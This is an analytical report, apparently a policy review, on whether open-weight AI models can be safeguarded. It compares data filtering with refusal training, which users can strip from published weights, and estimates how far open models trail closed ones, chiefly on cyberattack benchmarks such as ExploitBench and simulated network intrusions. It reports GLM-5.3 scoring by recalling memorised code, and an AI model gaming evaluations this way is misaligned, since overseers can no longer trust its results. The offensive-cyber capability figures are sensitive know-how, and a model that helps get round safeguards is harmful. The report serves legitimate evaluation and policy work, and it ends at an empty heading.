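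In the studies reviewed, filtering an entire field of science or engineering out of the training data seems to give lasting protection. Filtering out narrow scientific topics does not, nor does filtering meant to shape simple tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. One plausible reason is that restoring a whole field requires teaching the model a great deal, whereas a narrow gap can be filled quickly and a tendency can be changed with only a few examples.

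### Reducing a model's ability to attack computers

In autumn 2026, several Chinese developers began applying the same idea to cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities would reach a level where they could cause real harm, and that their biological abilities would soon follow.

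Ding and Anderson do not say how much ability the models lost or exactly how the companies reduced it. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber offence from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". He said no existing method could eliminate a model's risk.

A model that never learned certain skills should be harder to restore than one that learned them and was then trained to perform badly. An outside tester could investigate this by measuring Hy4's attack skills as published, training it further on security material, and measuring them again. If the skills returned after a little training, the reduction was shallow. To find out how much ability Tencent had removed, the tester would also need the version from before the change. Zhang observes that evaluators often keep their methods for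 such tests private, which may stop dangerous details from spreading but makes the results hard for others to verify.

Filtering training data is likely to be harder in cybersecurity than in biology because attack skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Programmers study how software fails so they can fix it, and attackers study the same failures to see whether they give control of the machine. Much of what a model needs for either job comes from source code, bug reports and technical manuals. A model developer could delete every hacking tutorial from the training data and still produce a model that finds security flaws, because it would still learn to read code carefully. Deleting the code as well would ruin the model for programming, its main commercial use.

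Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap in biology too, since vaccine research draws on knowledge of the viruses that vaccines protect against. But most users of a general-purpose model never need detailed virology, so a developer can filter out much of the field and lose few customers. Casper and colleagues treat as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security.

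A developer that wants to sell a good security assistant has a reason to train the same skills that a weakened release is supposed to lack. iXBT reports that Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Mistral says this improved the model's programming and defensive cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and safely fix vulnerabilities in code. An attacker also needs to find and reproduce vulnerabilities.

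General improvements to a model may also restore abilities that a filter removed. gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed long tasks badly. If other models fail for the same reason, a developer who removes security knowledge but builds a more persistent programming agent could still produce a better attacker. Missing facts are also easy to supply, because software makers publish details of their flaws so that customers will install the fixes. Kumari reports that Anthropic got a working exploit from the small model GLM-5.3-Flash using only public information of this kind about one Chrome flaw, along with another known flaw.

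### When a safeguard is a limit on ability

Refusal training leaves a model's ability in place and tries to restrict who benefits from it, while filtering lowers the ability itself. In the invented example from the start, an open model succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time. Suppose one developer adds refusals that stop 96.6% of attempts, and another uses filtering to cut the success rate to 2%.

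| Developer's choice | Success with the original copy | Success after a user removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals that stop 96.6% of attempts | 0.34% | 10% |
| Filtering that cuts ability to 2% | 2% | 2% |

In ordinary use, refusals make a model safer than filtering does, but only until someone removes them. Stripping refusals from a filtered model gains a determined user nothing, because the missing ability still has to be restored. That may be easy or hard, depending on the field and on how the developer lowered the ability.

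The 2% in the last row reflects both a limit of the model and a control on its use, because the developer deliberately kept the model from doing better. The claim that ability, and not control, limits open-source users assumes that these are separate causes. They are separate for refusals and account bans, but not for filtered data or the reduced cyber skills of Hy4. For these last two safeguards, it is also too strong to say that nothing on a published model stops a determined user. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood an attack many times larger than one that would defeat ordinary refusal training, though an attacker with more resources might still have succeeded.

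Some developers already base their safety case on their model's low ability, whether or not they lowered it on purpose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model is a capable assistant for familiar kinds of software exploit but cannot carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. A model rated "Limited" for cyber risk must not materially expand the threat beyond that of comparable open-weight models. This kind of rating does not depend on refusals, so it remains informative after a user has removed them. But the baseline rises whenever another company publishes a stronger model, as it did in the gpt-oss tests.

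How much it helps to weaken a model also depends on which other models people can get. A user who finds Hy4 poor at attacks can download GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. A developer's restraint therefore limits what determined users can do only if its model would otherwise have been the best available for the task.

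## How far behind the best closed models are open models?

By most general measures, the best open-weight models are two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because open models differ and because people use different tests and count the months differently.

### Months behind and points behind

To measure a lag, take an open model's score on some test and find out when a closed model first scored at least as well. The formula, as given by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is

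lag = D − T

where D is the date the open model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of difficult tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But by June the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5, with a score of 60, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in time and nine points behind the leader.

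The gap in points gives some idea of how much more people could do today if closed models had no controls, and the lag of how long those controls can delay them. The lag is only a rough guide because it measures how long ago closed models were at open models' current level. Open models may take more or less time to reach the level of today's closed models.

Open models can score almost as well as the best closed models and still be months behind them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found that DeepSeek's R1 had brought the gap in scores close to zero by February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after a closed model had reached its level. Mozilla and Raschka used different tests, but both could be right if closed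 models improved little during those four months.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had a similar score. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Raschka put its lag at 93 days. A model's lag is shortest on its release day, so an average over every day of the year will usually be longer than a release-day figure.

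### The main estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it reported that open models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was seven ECI points. The lag varied greatly. It took about 14 months for an open model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

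Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This does not show that open models had fallen further behind, because four months is well within the first study's margin of error, and that study averaged the lag over levels of ability while this one averaged it over days.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has estimated longer gaps. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2. The next official assessment, by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), covered only Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

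Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) says the figure comes from a composite leaderboard run by AI World. (Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models.)

The newest figures come from Raschka. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over long periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, had 337 points and was about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind.

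Estimates for the same model can also differ. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, while Raschka's index gives about three.

| Open model | Weights published | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Tests by CAISI | About 8 months |
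| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Tests by CAISI | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Judgement of thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 2.1 months |

Depending on the tests used, DeepSeek V4 Pro has either the longest lag in the table or nearly the shortest. On the Intelligence Index, it lagged by 2.2 months, the smallest lag yaroslavvb had found for any leading open model up to June 2026. The measured lag varies more with the choice of tests than with the choice of model.

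### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch's two averages for 2026, a gap of eight points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent. The best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate closed models would need 6.4 months to gain eight points.

One reason is that the best score rises in jumps, when a company releases a new model, and stays flat in between. The effect is visible with Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. These are some of the closed models that led the index before and after that date:

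| Closed model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

On 23 April Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6, was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. At a steady 15 points a year, that would be 6.2 months of progress. But the first closed model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released 5.1 months earlier. It raised the best score to 153.5 in a single day, so the 1.9 points above 151.6 add to the gap in points but not to the lag in months.

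Kimi K2.6 came out three days before GPT-5.5 Pro, when GPT-5.4 Pro was still in the lead. The gap was then 6.1 points and the lag was five months. GPT-5.5 Pro's release widened the gap by 1.6 points, but the lag grew by only three days.

Jumps account for about a month of the difference in this example, but Epoch's treatment of ties accounts for more of it in the averages. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the 6.4 months that steady progress would imply.

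### What the lag means for the length of tasks

Points on an index are hard to relate to what people can do with a model. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months. On this estimate, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months and open models' every 3.9 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

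Suppose the best closed model can now handle tasks of length H. If its horizon doubles every 5.5 months, then 4.4 months ago it was H divided by 2^(4.4/5.5). Open models are at that level now, so the ratio between the two horizons is

2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 6.9 hours (12 divided by 1.74).

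On Mozilla's figures, closed models were at open models' present level 4.4 months ago, a lag calculated from the closed models' doubling time because it goes back along their trend. Open models would need only 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level, because they have 0.8 of a doubling to make up at 3.9 months per doubling. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, which is a good reason not to extend the trends far.

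Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and the ratio is sensitive to the doubling time. If closed models' horizons doubled every four months, a 4.4-month lag would mean a ratio of 2.14. Mozilla also says that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours, which is too generous because a model with an eight-hour horizon fails about half of eight-hour tasks. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla advocates open models and that Mozilla's chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

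### Why the real lag may be longer

Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark raises its score more than its general ability. Developers cannot do this for private benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on those. It thinks this is probably because open-model developers work harder to improve their public scores, and it warns that its four-month estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

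Open models tend to lag further behind on less familiar tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trailed by about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. They trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but was well behind them in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

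The blogger thezvi also suspected that Kimi K3 would do better on benchmarks than in practice. All its published scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically generates much more text than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do on similar tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues more broadly in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He cites tests in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further behind when a simulated attack required them to combine many skills. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in the comparison, but the tests were the UK government's.

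In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the better software Anthropic has built around its models. A criminal who downloads Kimi K3 does not get Anthropic's software, although free alternatives exist.

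The Agent Arena leaderboard compares models using real sessions in which people give an agent long tasks. It counts signals such as whether users confirm that the work is done, complain or correct the agent, and how often its commands fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is less flattering than a two-month lag on an index, although a rank cannot be converted into months, especially if one company has several models near the top.

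The gap also varies widely between tasks. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on one test of professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. But it scored 31.5 to Opus 5.5's 65.0 on Program Bench, which involves writing whole programs. On some tasks, open models don't lag at all. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request.

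Closed models may also exist for months before the public can use them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They estimate that Fable was released about 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos. Open-model developers also hold finished models back. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 11 days before it published the weights. Adding the full 114 days to a four-month lag, for a total of nearly eight months, would therefore overstate the lag.

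Only the lag behind released models matters to users, since they can't use unreleased ones. The longer lag matters to officials who can test closed models before release, because it gives them more time to react.

### How the indices themselves change

Some of the apparent change in the gap between open and closed models comes from changes to the indices used to measure it. Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1. Its successor, Fable 5.1, later scored 53 on version 4.3. Because the tests changed between versions, the lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse.

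Epoch's scores also change as it adds results and revises its calculations. Kimi K2 was 15 points below GPT-5 in the data behind Epoch's October 2025 study but nine points below in the May 2026 data, although neither model had changed.

Applying a single version to every model avoids this problem but makes the ranking of older models unreliable. The tests in yaroslavvb's analysis are hard enough to separate the models of 2026, so most models from 2023 score near the bottom. The small model Solar Mini, for example, ranked above several stronger models of its time, and yaroslavvb had to exclude it by hand.

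Missing scores can make the lag look longer than it is. Epoch warned in October 2025 that it had too few results for some recent open models, including gpt-oss-120b, to give them a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no score in the May 2026 data, a month after its release.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. For each period, they chose benchmarks that were hard at the time and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning period, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the current agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude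 that the catch-up time halves with each period.

Using different benchmarks for each period avoids judging old models by tests far too hard for them. But three periods are very few for a trend, and the size of the fall depends on which closed model is chosen. With one choice, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 4.8, which is close to a halving. With another, it falls to six, a drop of less than a third.

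Other measures also show a shorter lag than in late 2024. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag reached 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before Kimi K3 appeared, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

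The decline is much less clear from an earlier starting point. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, about the same as the 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out more than two years later. Mozilla's first report found that closed models led by eight percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, before the gap widened again to 3.3 points. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which a closed-model company finds a new way to improve its models and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done. A study will find a shrinking lag if it starts just after such a breakthrough and a growing one if it starts just before the next.

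Open models may remain as far behind in ability even if their lag in months shrinks. Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, thezvi wrote, "but the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improve more in each one. Suppose the lag was once six months, when closed models' task-length horizons doubled every 7.5 months. Their horizons were then 2^(6/7.5), or 1.74, times as long as those of open models. Mozilla's present figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, give the same ratio.

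## What can open models do in tests of computer attack?

Tests of computer attack are a good way to check whether a lack of ability limits users of open models, because refusals hardly affect the results. The open models refuse few of the tasks, and evaluators usually test closed models with the providers' filters switched off.

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. By late 2026, open models could find flaws in software about as well as many closed ones, and the best of them could turn some flaws into working attacks. They were much less reliable at breaking into a whole network.

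### Short tasks and finding flaws

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' attack skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking weak encryption. AISI thinks that someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, and that eight need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The other 44 lie in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt.

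GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In earlier internal tests of open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it thinks its results slightly understate them.

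CAISI, the US testing centre, also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but found that the closed models of April 2026 were already well ahead, even on fairly short tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 difficult puzzles in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

Open models compare better when the task is to find flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that GLM-5.2's successor scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which models try to reproduce known flaws. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%.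 Chance could account for differences this small, so the three models are effectively tied.

A Security, an Israeli company, reported an even more favourable result for open models in November 2026. It planted 14 flaws in each of its test networks of web applications and had seven models search for them using its own attack software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across three runs. These scores equal 13 and 12 of the 14 flaws, so the order of the top three matters little. The five closed models came from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and none came from Anthropic.

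A Security had built its applications for the test, so the models could not have seen them in training. This precaution is important because when the security company Irregular planted flaws in existing open-source code, it found that GLM-5.3's memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). A model that remembers the original can spot what someone has changed, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw in real software, where the original itself contains the mistake. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory probably inflates the scores of both kinds.

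### From a flaw to a working attack

Finding a flaw in software is often much easier than using it. Crashing a program can prove that it has a flaw, but an attacker usually wants the program to run instructions the attacker has chosen, and modern software has defences against this. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that earlier tests typically stopped once a model had shown that a flaw was real, so they gave little evidence of whether the flaw could be used to do harm.

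ExploitBench, the source of the ten Chrome tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, tests how far a model can take an attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, Chrome's engine for web code. A model receives a flawed copy of V8 along with the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions inside V8. A model can therefore get a respectable score without completing an attack.

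In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. It had not matched the jumps in cyber ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had ever seen. AISI had warned that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones did not show whether open models would make similar jumps.

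Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes, though Mythos Preview might be several percentage points better.

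Anthropic also ran an internal test called Binary Exploitation, in which a model has to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on any. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports scores of 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero here even though it found the most planted flaws in A Security's web applications, which is a different kind of attack work.

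Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 much further behind the best closed models than Anthropic's figures do, mostly because the two companies compared it with different Anthropic models. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, announced in April, for its comparison, while Z.ai used a newer model. Z.ai's table labels that model "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the same scores to Mythos 5.

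| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | – | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, share of abilities shown | 24.4% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | – | 50 | 56 | – | – |
| ExploitGym, successes within two hours | 29 | 105 | 157 | 181 | 216 |
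| Binary Exploitation, successes in 100 tasks | 0 | 4 | 6 | – | – |

The 57.2% for Mythos Preview comes from CAISI, and Z.ai reported the other scores in that row. CAISI and Z.ai used different set-ups, so differences of a few points mean little, but GLM-5.3 was clearly close to Mythos Preview and well behind the newer models. Anthropic and Z.ai therefore agree more closely than it seems from their headline figures. Their agreement is more useful because both companies have a commercial interest in the comparison.

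GLM-5.3 does less well on ExploitGym, which covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and many other open-source programs. A model has to gain unauthorised control of a target and retrieve a secret from it. Cheng and colleagues found that, with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, or 226 times if attacks using other flaws are included. Z.ai reports 105 successes for GLM-5.3, which is about two thirds of the lower figure and less than half of the higher one.

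These ExploitGym figures are only roughly comparable, because Z.ai used 869 of the tasks and adjusted the time limit for differences in the models' speed. Still, they suggest that GLM-5.3 comes closer to Mythos Preview in attacking V8 than in attacking a wider range of software. ExploitGym's standard version switches off some of the defences that real software has, so none of the scores measures how often a model would succeed against an up-to-date computer.

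### Flaws in current software

ExploitBench tests models on old flaws and gives them the fix, an advantage that real attackers sometimes have too. Developers of open-source programs often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it, and the fix can reveal the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. Such an attack works only if someone visits a malicious page before their browser updates, so an open model with this skill makes any delay in updating more dangerous.

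Anthropic also had human researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. Kumari says that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. Because people worked with the model, these results alone do not show how much it added to what they could have done without it.

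Two earlier open models did worse when they had to do such research alone. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, a model investigates real software for a long time with an open-ended goal. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 read source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but never turned this into a working attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 also made progress but had no verified successes.

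GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about three months later. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that such models "have now arrived". The evidence on V8 flaws supports this claim, but the ExploitGym figures suggest that "Mythos-level" is too generous a description of GLM-5.3 overall.

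### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who breaks into one computer often has to move through several others to reach anything valuable. AISI tests whether models can do this in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten runs.

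GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks even at release. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular skill or could not keep a long plan going.

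Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. A year earlier, OpenAI's altered gpt-oss and rival open models had failed on every simulated network when they were given no help, though OpenAI used different networks.

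Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so its true success rate on this network could be below 1% or above 40%. Its average progress is better evidence, and it also puts Kimi K3 clearly between GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models.

A small difference in reliability has a large effect on long attacks. Suppose that a model gets through each of the 32 steps with the same probability p, and that a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing the attack is

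p^32.

If a model has the same chance of completing each of an attack's 32 steps and cannot retry any, one that completes the whole attack 10% of the time must complete each step about 93.1% of the time (0.10^(1/32)). One that completes the attack 65% of the time must complete each step about 98.7% of the time (0.65^(1/32)). A difference of less than six percentage points on each step becomes 55 points over the whole attack. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so these figures are not estimates of the models' reliability. But they help explain how an open model can be nearly level on short tasks and far behind on long ones.

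Irregular's results fit this explanation. In its CyScenarioBench tests, a model attempts long attacks based on real incidents. It has to choose its route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages but did not finish any scenario. Irregular thought GLM-5.2's technical skill on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which did better on the long scenarios. It concluded that GLM-5.2 mainly lacked the ability to sustain a long chain of steps, which OpenAI had also found to be the main weakness of gpt-oss.

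In July, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one of these scenarios. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 at least once. Irregular says that every model with published results scored 0% at the end of 2025. The first closed model to show this kind of progress seems to have been GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If so, the first open model to complete a scenario came seven to eight months later, a slightly longer lag than AISI found on its simulated network.

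The leading closed models have since improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Counting a scenario as complete after a single success also favours the less reliable model.

A study published in November by the evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap between a DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a version of an OpenAI model that only approved partners can use. In one scenario, the models broke into a company network through its public website. In the other, they had to break into one company to reach another's systems. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's model achieved 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%.

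In the harder scenario, DeepSeek's open model achieved 21 of 31 objectives (68%), 19 points behind OpenAI's model, which achieved 27 (87%). If Vals gave both scenarios equal weight, the averages imply that DeepSeek's model scored about 78% in the easier one and OpenAI's about 75%. The open model was therefore probably level or slightly ahead on the easier attack.

Vals also used an easier measure than AISI did. It counted the objectives a model achieved, so a model could score well without completing the whole attack. The models followed multi-stage instructions, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If those instructions set out part of the attack path, the models had less planning to do, and open models have tended to fail at planning.

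### Networks with defences

Almost all these networks were easy targets. "The Last Ones" contains a deliberate route for the attacker, and nobody is watching for intruders. A model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. A high score therefore shows only that a model can carry out an attack when nobody is trying to stop it.

AISI reduced the problem with a new network, Zero Energy, built with the security company SpecterOps. The network has no planted route, and it includes software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

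Even this network was easier to attack than many real ones. No security staff or AI system responded to the attacks, and AISI had turned off an important Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

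These results still give some idea of what open models cannot yet do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and had twice as many successes on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy in every run, so GLM-5.3 would probably fail too. This is an inference from other tests, and a skilled person guiding GLM-5.3 might get further.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

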